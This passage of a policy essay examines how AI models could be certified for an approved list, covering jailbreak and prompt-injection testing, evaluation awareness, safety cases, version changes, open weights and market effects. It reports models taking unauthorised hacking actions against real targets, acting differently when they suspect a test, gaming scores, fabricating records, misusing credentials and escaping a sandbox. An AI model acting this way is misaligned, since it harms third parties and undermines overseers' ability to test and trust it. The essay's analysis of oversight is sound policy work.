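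Some bad behaviour appears only after release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's hacking tests in July 2026, the month after the model's release. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", a change its system card attributes to incidents like this one. A certifier who had accepted the earlier estimate would have relied on a judgement that the developer soon revised.

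### Whether the safeguards hold

Testers check safeguards by posing as hostile users and trying to obtain forbidden help. They record how many attempts succeed and how harmful the answers are. A successful attempt is called a jailbreak, and a pass means that the testers found no serious one in the time they had. The September system card reports only that Anthropic had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1.

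Testing before release can miss ways around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, using a method that thousands of hours of testing had not found. If the bypass was as minor as Anthropic believes, the testers missed a small flaw and the government overreacted. Whether or not Anthropic is right, a safeguards standard has to define how serious a bypass must be for a model to fail, or people will have the same argument over each new bypass.

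The startup Gray Swan publishes a comparison of how well many developers' models resist a related attack, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. Across 15 kinds of attack, the success rate was 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Because the attackers are third parties rather than the model's own users, the figures are only a rough guide to how well a model resists a determined customer.

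Even a 2.3% success rate may be too high for a catastrophic risk. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. A pass mark per attempt therefore means little unless the standard also specifies how many attempts it assumes and how soon the developer would notice them.

### When the model recognises the test

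These results matter only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, puts this in doubt. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that, in one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind this finding, concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

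A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test affects the model's choices. It found this in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and complains that Anthropic doesn't report which way the choices changed or by how much. The complaint seems fair, because without that information nobody can correct the audit's results.

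The best measurement so far found that models behaved worse in a safety test than in real use. Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how six models responded to warnings in the test with how they responded in similar situations taken from real, anonymised programming sessions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions. Apollo Research (2026) warns of the opposite problem, that a system able both to deceive and to recognise tests could appear harmless until it was in use.

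Models' beliefs about what was being tested seem to explain much of the gap. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected them 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious planted instructions. In the second case, it presumably treated the warning as one of those instructions. The study covers only six models and describes the match between test cases and real ones as approximate.

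OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the models that scored better in the test still tended to behave better in real use. If this holds generally, a tester can say with some confidence that Heron is better behaved than an older model, but can't say how often Heron will misbehave after release. A rule that a new model must do no worse than one already on sale would therefore suit the evidence better than a fixed pass mark, although it would carry over any mistake made in approving the older model.

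A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't excuse bad behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers add that some models say they are in a simulation even in real use. A sensible certifier would therefore count bad behaviour in full, whatever the model believed about its situation, and give good behaviour less weight when the model suspected a test.

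Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but OpenAI finds that an environment that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Testers with deep access can also examine a model's internal activity for awareness of being tested that its written reasoning doesn't mention. IAPS's policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* urges developers to keep this reasoning readable, because much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance comes from reading it. The brief also notes that developers have used models to help debug the systems that evaluate them, which would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage those systems.

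### What 10,000 clean trials prove

Suppose a tester gives Heron 10,000 independent trials, all drawn from the same kind of use, and Heron never fails. The true failure rate might be zero, but it might also be small enough for the tester to have missed it by luck. If each use fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in 10,000 trials is

(1 − p)^10,000

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that Heron fails in no more than about 3 in 10,000 uses. (Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is close to three divided by the number of trials.) A popular model might handle a billion similar uses, and at that failure rate it would fail 300,000 times. Society could tolerate 300,000 rude sentences, but not one attack on a power grid. The tester would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the bound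 down to one in a million.

Real use also differs from the trials. The tester chose the questions, whereas attackers look for whichever questions work and share them with each other. Users run Heron for longer than the tester did and connect it to software that the tester never saw. Some differences make real use safer, since most people never ask for anything dangerous. But statistical formulas can't correct for any of these differences, because they assume that real use matches the trials. The trials are also rarely independent of each other. If the 10,000 trials are 100 questions with the wording changed, and Heron responds the same way to every version of a question, the tester has learned about only 100 cases, and the bound rises from 0.03% to about 3%.

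### How many dangerous models pass

A certifier judges models one at a time, but the public cares about the whole approved list. In a second invented example, developers submit 1,000 models, and 10% are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones.

Of the 100 dangerous models, 80 fail and 20 pass. Of the 900 safe models, 90 fail and 810 pass. The list then contains 830 models, of which 20 are dangerous, so the test has cut the dangerous share from 10% to 2.4%. It has also produced 170 refusals, more than half of them mistaken, so developers would have good grounds for demanding an appeal.

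| Dangerous models the test catches | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Dangerous share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| 40% | 60 | 810 | 6.9% |
| 10% | 90 | 810 | 10% |

If dangerous models behaved well whenever they recognised a test, the test would catch fewer of them. If it caught 40%, the share of listed models that are dangerous would rise to 6.9%. A test that caught only 10% would fail dangerous models no more often than safe ones, and a buyer would learn nothing from seeing a model on the list. The list would look the same to outsiders in all three cases, with between 830 and 900 approved models, each with a certificate.

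A real regime would examine perhaps 20 frontier models a year. With the same invented rates, two of the 20 would be dangerous, and a catch rate of 80% would let one dangerous model onto the list about every two and a half years. A catch rate of 40% would let through more than one a year. The authority would see too few cases to learn the catch rate from experience, at least before harm occurs. It could estimate the rate by sending testers some models with planted faults and counting how many they found, though planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

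### Safety cases

Because no single score can show whether a model is safe, some specialists prefer a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer proposes the argument and a reviewer tries to find flaws in it, whereas with a pass mark the authority decides in advance what evidence is enough.

For Heron, the main claim might be that offering the model through the developer's own app will not noticeably raise the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

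1. The safeguards stop nearly all requests for attack code, as outside testers found when they tried to get past them.
2. If someone did get past them, the developer would notice in time to close the account, as its staff showed in surprise drills.
3. Heron doesn't attack anything on its own initiative, as propensity tests and months of in-house use indicate.
4. No other route from Heron to a catastrophic attack is likely, in the opinion of named experts.

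A reviewer who distrusts the drills can challenge the second claim and see at once how much of the argument depends on it. The example also shows why the three kinds of test belong together. If a capability test had given good reason to think Heron was very bad at hacking, the developer could have dropped the first two claims.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, includes eight numbered claims in its argument about misaligned models. One is that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to exist without Anthropic knowing about it. Four sub-claims support this claim, and one of them relies on Anthropic's own alignment assessment. The limitations listed in the report include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. If that limitation is serious, the sub-claim that relies on the assessment is weaker than it looks.

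A safety case can include evidence that would not count toward a pass mark. OpenAI runs fixed tests, monitors real use, and conducts audits in which AI agents with a large computing budget search for ways to make a model misbehave. The audits have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI plans to make such audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

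A safety case can be badly flawed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A safety case for the aircraft type had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found it full of errors and blamed a general assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was safe anyway. People who argue for a conclusion they already hold tend not to look hard for reasons against it, and an AI developer with a launch date strongly wants to conclude that its model is safe.

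Safety cases are also harder than scores to use for a closed list. Two reviewers may disagree about the same argument, and a refused developer can complain that a rival was approved with a weaker one. Small doubts also add up. If a case depends on four independent claims and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 81% sure of the whole case. It would probably work better to use both methods, with a few fixed tests that every model must pass and a safety case for whatever the tests can't measure.

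### What imperfect tests still achieve

Defenders of testing can accept nearly all of these criticisms and reply that imperfect tests still catch gross failures. The large differences between current models make this plausible. In another Gray Swan test, with 25 scenarios, models could obtain a high score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Evaluation awareness and unlucky sampling cannot reasonably explain such a large difference. Developers may start to build models that do well on a known test, as makers of other products have done, but this takes effort and is harder when testers keep their scenarios private.

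Testing also makes faults public. Anthropic's September system card discloses that Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in an outside partner's sandbox to read files it should not have reached, and that it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A hospital, for example, can use that advice whether or not anyone restricts the models.

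AISI's findings also reach developers early enough for them to strengthen safeguards before wider release, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. AISI has no power to approve or ban a model, so disclosure and early repair don't depend on a closed list. But somebody must have the power to refuse a grossly faulty model to keep it off the market when its developer wants to sell it. The evidence for refusing a model can be much stronger than the evidence for passing one.

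## Which version is certified, and what happens when it changes

A test result applies only to what the testers examined. The argument's fourth premise is that users get the same product that was tested. This is hard to guarantee for an AI product because its developer can change it every day without changing its name. Some of the most important changes don't alter the model itself.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed plainly bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In July xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours. xAI blamed an update that had brought back old instructions, and said the underlying language model was not the cause. An approved list that identified products only by name would not have shown either change.

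### What a certificate has to identify

A certificate for Heron would have to identify at least six things. Changing any of them can change the risk.

| Part | A change that leaves the name alone | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains Heron further on records of successful break-ins | Heron finds attacks that it missed in the tests |
| System instructions (text placed before every conversation) | The developer deletes a line telling Heron to ask for proof that the user owns the network | Heron helps people attack networks they don't own |
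| Safeguards | The developer loosens a filter after complaints about false alarms | More attack code reaches users |
| Tools | Heron gains internet access and can run programs | Heron can carry out attacks that it could previously only describe |
| Surrounding software | A new program lets Heron work for 40 hours instead of two | Heron finishes tasks that it used to abandon |
| Permitted customers | Sales widen from vetted security firms to anyone with a payment card | Criminals get the same abilities as defenders |

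The weights are the easiest part to identify. A tester can compute a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes. Someone who downloads open weights can check the fingerprint in minutes. Customers of a hosted model never see the file, so only an inspector with access to the developer's servers could confirm that the hosted model uses the certified weights. A fingerprint is also too strict for some purposes. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, and this changes the fingerprint even when it barely affects the model's behaviour.

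Testing every combination of parts isn't feasible, since six parts with only three versions each would produce 729 combinations. A certifier could instead test the most permissive arrangement, with the weakest safeguards and the most tools, and let the certificate cover anything stricter. This works reasonably well for tools and customers, where it is usually clear which of two arrangements is stricter. It doesn't work for weights, and it works only partly for instructions, since a sentence added to make Heron more helpful may also make it easier to mislead.

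### Three definitions of a change that matters

If every small change needed a new certificate, developers would stop making small improvements. Regulators have set very different thresholds for when a change is large enough to need one.

The U.S. House text of the July FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are enabling a new kind of fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding a feature. The definition is somewhat circular, because a developer has to know whether a change needs an assessment before it can tell whether the change is substantial. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to write clearer criteria. Until then, developers would mostly judge for themselves, using a process described in their own safety frameworks.

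The bill is also unclear about whether retraining counts as a substantial modification. Its definition of a frontier model treats fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as kinds of substantial modification, but its formal definition of "substantial modification" mentions only deployment. A developer that retrained Heron and offered it in the same way could argue that it had not substantially modified it, unless the result counted as a new model. Even when a modification clearly qualifies, the developer only has to publish a report by the time it releases the changed model, though the Under Secretary may order an extra assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares recent state laws with an earlier federal draft, and both contain a similar reporting duty. The bill's definition may change in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version.

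In the European Union, whether a changed model counts as a new one depends on who changes it. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July, a model's life begins with its main training run, and it remains the same model whatever its developer does to it afterwards. The developer of a model with "systemic risk", the EU's term for risks from the most capable models, must keep assessing those risks throughout the model's life, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Because assessment is continuous, nobody has to decide which of the developer's own updates are large, but there is no fixed version to certify for an approved list.

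The guidelines suggest that an outsider who modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If Heron took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the threshold is about 6.7 × 10^25, more than six times the 10^25 at which EU law presumes that a model is among the most capable in existence. If the outsider can neither find out nor estimate how much computing power Heron took, the threshold falls to a third of 10^25, which is 20 times lower, so a customer can take on a provider's duties because the developer kept that figure secret.

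The European Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach the threshold. Its *General FAQ* presents this as a benefit, since most companies can adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. The FAQ also notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

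The computing power used to change a model is a poor measure of danger when the change removes something. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues stripped the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A similar modification to Heron would use far less than a third of the computing power used to train it.

Under a December 2022 law, the maker of an AI medical device can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA accepts it, the maker can carry out those changes without asking again, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. For example, a plan for software that finds lung nodules might allow the maker to release a version retrained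 on images from new scanners if that version still finds at least 95% of the nodules in a fixed set of test images.

| Change to Heron | July FRONTIER Act | European Commission guidelines | A plan like the FDA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the filter | Probably not substantial | Same model; the developer keeps assessing | No new review if the plan allows it and the tests pass |
| The developer trains the weights 10% further | Unclear | Same model; the developer keeps assessing | New review, unless the plan allows it |
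| A customer cheaply removes Heron's refusals | Only the decision to offer fine-tuning clearly counts | The customer doesn't become a provider | New review |
| The developer adds internet access | Substantial, if it calls for a new risk assessment | Same model; the developer keeps assessing | New review, unless the plan allows it |
| The developer publishes the weights | Substantial, if it calls for a new risk assessment | Same model; the developer keeps assessing | New review |

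The FDA's approach suits a closed list best, because everyone knows beforehand which changes keep the certificate valid. It would work well for Heron's filter. The plan could let the developer retrain the filter every week, as long as it still blocked 99% of the attacks in a set held by the tester and refused no more than 5% of harmless requests. The approach would work much less well for the weights, because Heron has thousands of uses, unlike a nodule detector, which has one. Heron's developer often can't predict what further training will do, so a plan broad enough to cover new weights would come close to a promise to test them later.

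### The patch that isn't on the list

Cryptography has had a list of approved products, identified by exact version, since 1995. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run it together. Accredited private laboratories test cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt and sign data, against a standard called FIPS 140. Government staff review each report and publish the modules that pass. US federal agencies must use a listed module when they encrypt sensitive data, and NIST regards data encrypted with anything else as unprotected. This is a purchasing list, and other buyers can ignore it.

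An entry gives the module's version number and the operating systems the laboratory tested it on. The vendor may declare that the module also works on other systems, but the programme doesn't vouch for that.

To get onto the list in 2023 and 2024, vendors commonly spent months in the laboratory and then waited more than a year for the government's review. OpenSSL, free software that encrypts much of the web's traffic, released version 3.1.2 in August 2023. That version's cryptographic module received a certificate under the current standard in March 2025, the same month the project stopped supporting the 3.1 series.

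The delay becomes dangerous when a listed module turns out to have a flaw. The vendor may fix it within a day, but the fixed version has a new number and no certificate. A federal agency must then either keep the listed version, with a flaw that attackers now know about, or break the rule by installing the safer one. The programme has a faster route for repairs to publicly known flaws, which shortens the wait but doesn't remove it, because the laboratory must still retest what the repair affects. In 2025 FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, adopted a policy that gives cloud companies more freedom to run patched versions of validated modules.

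OpenSSL reduces the problem by keeping its validated module in a separate file, so users can update the rest of the software without changing the module. But the certificate then covers less of the software. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 let attackers read passwords and secret keys from the memory of servers running OpenSSL. The faulty code was outside the validated module, so agencies with a certified module were as exposed as anyone else.

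Heron's developer would face the patch problem much more often, because people constantly find new ways round a model's safeguards. When Amazon researchers bypassed the filter on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic responded with a new filter. Under a strict list, the certificate would have covered only the old, flawed filter. A better rule would let a developer tighten safeguards at once, provided it told the tester the same day and submitted to a check afterwards. The check is still necessary because a new filter can have a different flaw or, like Anthropic's, block more harmless work.

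### The life of a listing

A listing begins with its scope, which is the six parts in the certificate and the changes the developer may make to them. It should also have an end date. FIPS 140 certificates normally last five years, after which the module moves to a historical list. Agencies may keep using it in existing systems if they accept the risk, but shouldn't buy it for new ones.

Five years would be far too long for Heron, since better tools can make a model more capable even if its weights never change. An expiry date of a year or less would force testers to re-examine it. Renewals also take up testers' time. If 24 models were on the list and each certificate lasted a year, testers would average two renewals a month on top of testing new models.

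Between reviews, somebody has to check that the product on sale is still the certified one. Testers could open ordinary customer accounts, without telling the developer which ones, and regularly send the questions used in the original assessment. A sudden change in the answers would suggest that the developer had altered something. These checks would catch a weakened filter more easily than a change that shows up only in rare situations, so testers would also need access to the developer's records of what it changed and when.

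If a check finds a serious fault, suspension should come quickly and affect as little as possible. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an IVO that decides an earlier favourable finding no longer holds has seven days to report that decision. The developer then has up to 21 days to send the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion of that response. A model could stay on sale for those four weeks, unless the danger were imminent enough for an emergency order.

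The bill's emergency orders are more flexible than removal from a list. An order can apply to particular users, uses or channels, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. The Secretary of Commerce could therefore block access to Heron through its developer interface, where attackers can automate their requests, and leave the app running for hospitals and schools. The order must also state the conditions for lifting it. The 2026 controls on Fable 5 lacked this precision and took the model away from everybody.

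Delisting is for models with faults that nobody can repair or that the developer won't repair. The authority should distinguish delisting from ordinary expiry, as the FIPS programme does by keeping revoked certificates separate from historical ones. A hospital can reasonably take three months to replace a model whose certificate has expired, but that is too long if testers discover that Heron attacks other computers without being told to.

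### Why open weights can't be recalled

Delisting works on a hosted model because the authority can tell one company to stop serving it, which cuts off all customers at once. Copies of an open-weight model are on machines that the developer doesn't control and often doesn't know about.

The July bill extends an emergency order to versions made by altering the weights, and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act together with them. It would not bind a stranger who downloaded Heron last month and runs it at home. Congress could pass a broader law forbidding possession, but officials would still have to find the copies. Searching for the file's fingerprint would miss any slightly altered copy.

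Delisting open weights would still have some effect. Large download sites would remove them, cloud companies would stop offering the model, and most businesses would obey the law. But these are mainly the groups that were least likely to misuse it. An attacker who already had a copy would keep it, and an expiry date wouldn't change that.

A certifier therefore has to treat approval of open weights as permanent. Suppose testers discover after 90 days that Heron can do something far more dangerous than anyone knew. If Heron is hosted, the public was exposed for 90 days, but if its weights are open, the exposure continues for as long as anyone keeps a copy and the danger lasts. The certifier should also assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and so rely only on the capability tests, with some allowance for better tools in later years. Few highly capable models would meet this standard,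 and supporters of open weights can fairly object that it counts every possible misuse but not the benefit to defenders who use the same model.

Open weights do have one advantage for certification, because an honest user can confirm that a copy matches the certified file and keep it unchanged for years. The fourth premise holds more firmly for that user than for any customer of a hosted model, which the developer might have changed since it was certified.

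### Four models in seven weeks

The premise also depends on how fast testers can keep up with new models. In autumn 2026 Google released four models in seven weeks, or one about every 12 days. Little's law, a basic result in queueing theory, gives the average number under review at once:

number under review = models arriving per day × days each review takes

Google finished four models in 49 days. At that rate, it would finish about 2.4 newer models during a 30-day review (4/49 × 30) and about 4.9 during a 60-day review, so the list would always show models that Google already regarded as old.

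If five developers each released models as often as Google, testers would have about 12 models under review at once if each review took 30 days, or 24 if each took 60. With four testers who could each review one model a month, the backlog would grow by about eight models a month. Real demand would be lower, since not every developer releases so often and closely related models could share much of a review.

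These figures assume that a review starts as soon as the model arrives. Usually it would have to wait its turn. Imagine one team that needs an average of 10 days per model and receives models at Google's rate. It is busy about 82% of the time, which sounds manageable. But if models arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, the standard queueing formula gives an average of 54 days from submission to result:

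1 ÷ (1/10 − 4/49) ≈ 54

If the team cut its average review from ten days to eight, the total time would fall from 54 days to about 23, because most of the 54 days are spent waiting while other models are reviewed. Some spare capacity is therefore worth paying for, even though testers would sometimes have nothing to do. Booking reviews in advance would also help, since developers know months ahead roughly when a model will be ready.

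Such queues would affect the MONITOR Act more than any other bill in Congress, because under it a model would have to wait for approval.

### Certifying the developer instead

One way to avoid the queue is to certify the company and let it release models under its own procedures. The July FRONTIER Act mostly does this. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies are large enough to need an IVO, so the required half-yearly reports would total at least 10 or so a year. Reviewing each model instead would take about 150 reviews a year if all five companies released models at Google's pace. The bill would also create a public list of registered large developers, but the list would not include models.

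Certifying developers has advantages besides the smaller workload. The certificate doesn't lapse with every update, a developer can patch a filter immediately, and the assessment can cover models that only the developer's own staff use.

But a company with good procedures can still produce a dangerous model, even if this is less likely. The breast-implant maker PIP, for example, had certified procedures and still made a bad product. An assessor who visits twice a year may also not examine a model until months after its release. Customers learn less too, because a hospital choosing between two of a certified developer's models would know that the company has sound procedures, but not whether either model had passed a test.

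The FDA tried a version of this idea for medical software in its Pre-Cert pilot, which began in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Samsung. The pilot explored whether firms with a record of developing software well could face lighter review of individual products. The agency ended it in 2022 and concluded that such a scheme would need new legislation. The pilot didn't establish whether trusted companies' products would have stayed as safe with less review.

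A mixed system could certify the developer and require separate approval only for large changes, such as a clear jump in dangerous capability, a new kind of tool or the release of weights. If one in five of those 150 models needed full review, testers would review 30 a year, or about 2.5 at a time if each review took 30 days. The developer would usually be the first to decide whether a change was large, and it would have commercial reasons to call it small. An IVO could check a random sample of the changes the developer had classified as small, and the developer could lose the right to decide if too many turned out to be large.

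## How an approved list affects what users choose and who can compete

The fifth premise of the argument for a closed list is that listing steers users away from unlisted models. Users may avoid those models because they trust the list or because the law requires it, and in both cases unlisted developers lose customers. This is a benefit if their models are dangerous, but part of the harm in the seventh premise if the developers are merely small or foreign.

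### Buyers who cannot judge what they buy

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars as his main example of how hidden quality can ruin a market. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale and reduces the price further.

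Suppose a careful developer's model is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital and costs $80,000 to supply, while a careless developer's model is worth $40,000 and costs $30,000. If half the models on sale come from careful developers and hospitals can't tell which, a model is worth $70,000 on average. Hospitals won't pay more than that, so careful developers leave the market because they can't cover their costs. If at least two thirds of the models come from careful developers, the average is worth $80,000 or more and those developers can stay. Certification is therefore most useful where bad products are common and hard to spot.

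Hospitals can judge some qualities of a model for themselves. A doctor can find out in an afternoon whether it writes clear letters, but not whether it will obey instructions a stranger has hidden in a patient's email. Akerlof's problem arises only for qualities that buyers cannot judge themselves.

Hayne Leland's 1979 model predicts that a minimum standard, which removes the worst products, makes such markets work better when four conditions hold: buyers care a lot about quality, they would rather pay more than go without, they get little from a poor product, and quality is cheap to provide. Where these conditions fail, the standard mostly takes a cheap product away from people who were content with it. For example, a bakery that uses a mediocre AI model to write menus would lose from a standard designed for hospitals.

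Leland also found that an industry setting its own standard will probably set it too high, since a high standard keeps out competitors. This is a reason for caution about Demis Hassabis's proposal for a standards body that developers would belong to. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, re-examined the model and concluded that a lemons problem alone does not justify a minimum standard. Even where a standard helps, certification without a ban on uncertified products would probably do better, according to a summary of Leland's paper on the blog Healthcare Economist. The hospital could then insist on a certificate without the bakery having to do the same.

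### Pass marks, grades and bystanders

An approved list normally shows only that a model passed. Suppose the standard allows hidden instructions to succeed in up to 10% of attempts. Models with success rates of 1% and 9% for these attacks would both be listed, and a hospital using the list could not tell them apart. The developer of the weaker model would also have little commercial reason to improve it. Grading the two models A and C would show hospitals the difference and give that developer a reason to improve.

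Grades may also suit the evidence better than a pass mark, because OpenAI's comparison of test results with real use suggests that scores are better at ranking models than at predicting how often they misbehave. An error that affects all models equally can make many of them wrongly pass or fail without changing their order. However, a one-grade difference can be noise if the scores are close.

Certifiers may prefer to publish only a pass, because many firms will pay for one but few want to pay for a published mediocre grade. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) cites theoretical work which found that a certifier generally does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum.

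Better information helps users protect themselves, but the case for a closed list is mainly about preventing harm to other people. A strict filter will refuse some of a security firm's honest requests, while the benefit goes to a town whose water plant a criminal would otherwise have attacked. Even a well-informed firm therefore has a reason to choose a model with a looser filter. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of how the model's withdrawal affected the market, reports that some developers were calling it "Feeble" by the time it returned with a stricter filter. If criminals used an advisory list at all, they would use it to find out which models to try first.

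### Seals, hygiene grades and AI labels

Benjamin Edelman compared about half a million popular websites with the membership list of TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose software signed up for emails and installed downloads to see what happened. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Based on this data, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The pattern remained when he accounted for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

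TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants reported about themselves. It revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards led it to require any change. BBBOnLine's stricter seal, which required a detailed examination of applicants, did better. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, though a number that small could be partly luck. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applicants.

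TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that all the others had to make changes before they got a seal. Its rules also didn't cover some of what SiteAdvisor measured, such as how many emails a site sent, so a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But visitors who took the seal as a sign of general good conduct would have been misled whether or not the site followed those rules.

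This problem arises partly because the seal is voluntary, and a dubious site gains more from reassuring visitors than a famous one does. A closed list removes that cause because every developer has to apply. Its checks could still be lax, though, and a lax closed list would do more harm than a lax seal because its mistakes would have legal force.

The evidence on restaurant hygiene grades is more favourable. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants cards to display in their windows, with a grade based on their hygiene inspection score. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, uses three years of inspections and the tax records of 13,544 restaurants. A restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned about 5% more revenue than they would have with a B. Scores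 rose by about 5%, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

The fall in illness became a standard argument for disclosure, and nearly 30 jurisdictions later adopted grading. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. Southern California had suffered a huge salmonella outbreak just before the cards arrived, so illness was already falling. They also found the same "effect" when they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. In reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) found that illness in Los Angeles still fell relative to central and northern California, but not significantly relative to the rest of southern California. The original result could still hold if the cards also improved hygiene in neighbouring counties,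 but Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, question whether the cards could have done so immediately and on such a scale.

The work by Ho and colleagues weakens one of the other two findings, although they did not re-examine either. Jin and Leslie had used the illness data to rule out the possibility that scores rose because inspectors became more lenient. Without those data, leniency could explain the rise. The effect on revenue doesn't depend on the illness data, and it suggests that diners respond moderately to a clear grade.

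A missing grade is hard to interpret when disclosure is voluntary. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) reports that in Maricopa County, Arizona, where restaurants could choose whether to have their grades posted online, only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Among restaurants with an A, those with the best scores were less likely to post than those that only just earned it. Users of a voluntary list of AI models likewise couldn't safely assume that an unlisted model is bad.

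Research on labels for AI has mostly measured trust rather than choices. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). A label made respondents more willing to trust and use an AI system, especially where the stakes were high. Interviewees thought labels could ease worries about personal data but would do less to ease worries about how well a system performs. Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues ran a later online experiment, *In Seal We Trust?* (2024), and found that seals generally didn't raise trust, except among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal.

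Neither study shows whether labels cause people to trust AI too much. To find out, researchers would have to give people a labelled system that sometimes makes mistakes and count how many they catch. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) cites an experiment in which participants, even without a label, overlooked errors in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions 39% of the time. An approved list could lead people to miss more errors if they took a certificate about biological weapons risk as a sign that the model gives sound medical advice.

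### The Italian ban on ChatGPT

A legal restriction doesn't depend on trust. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Economists have used the block to study what people do when they suddenly lose access to an AI model.

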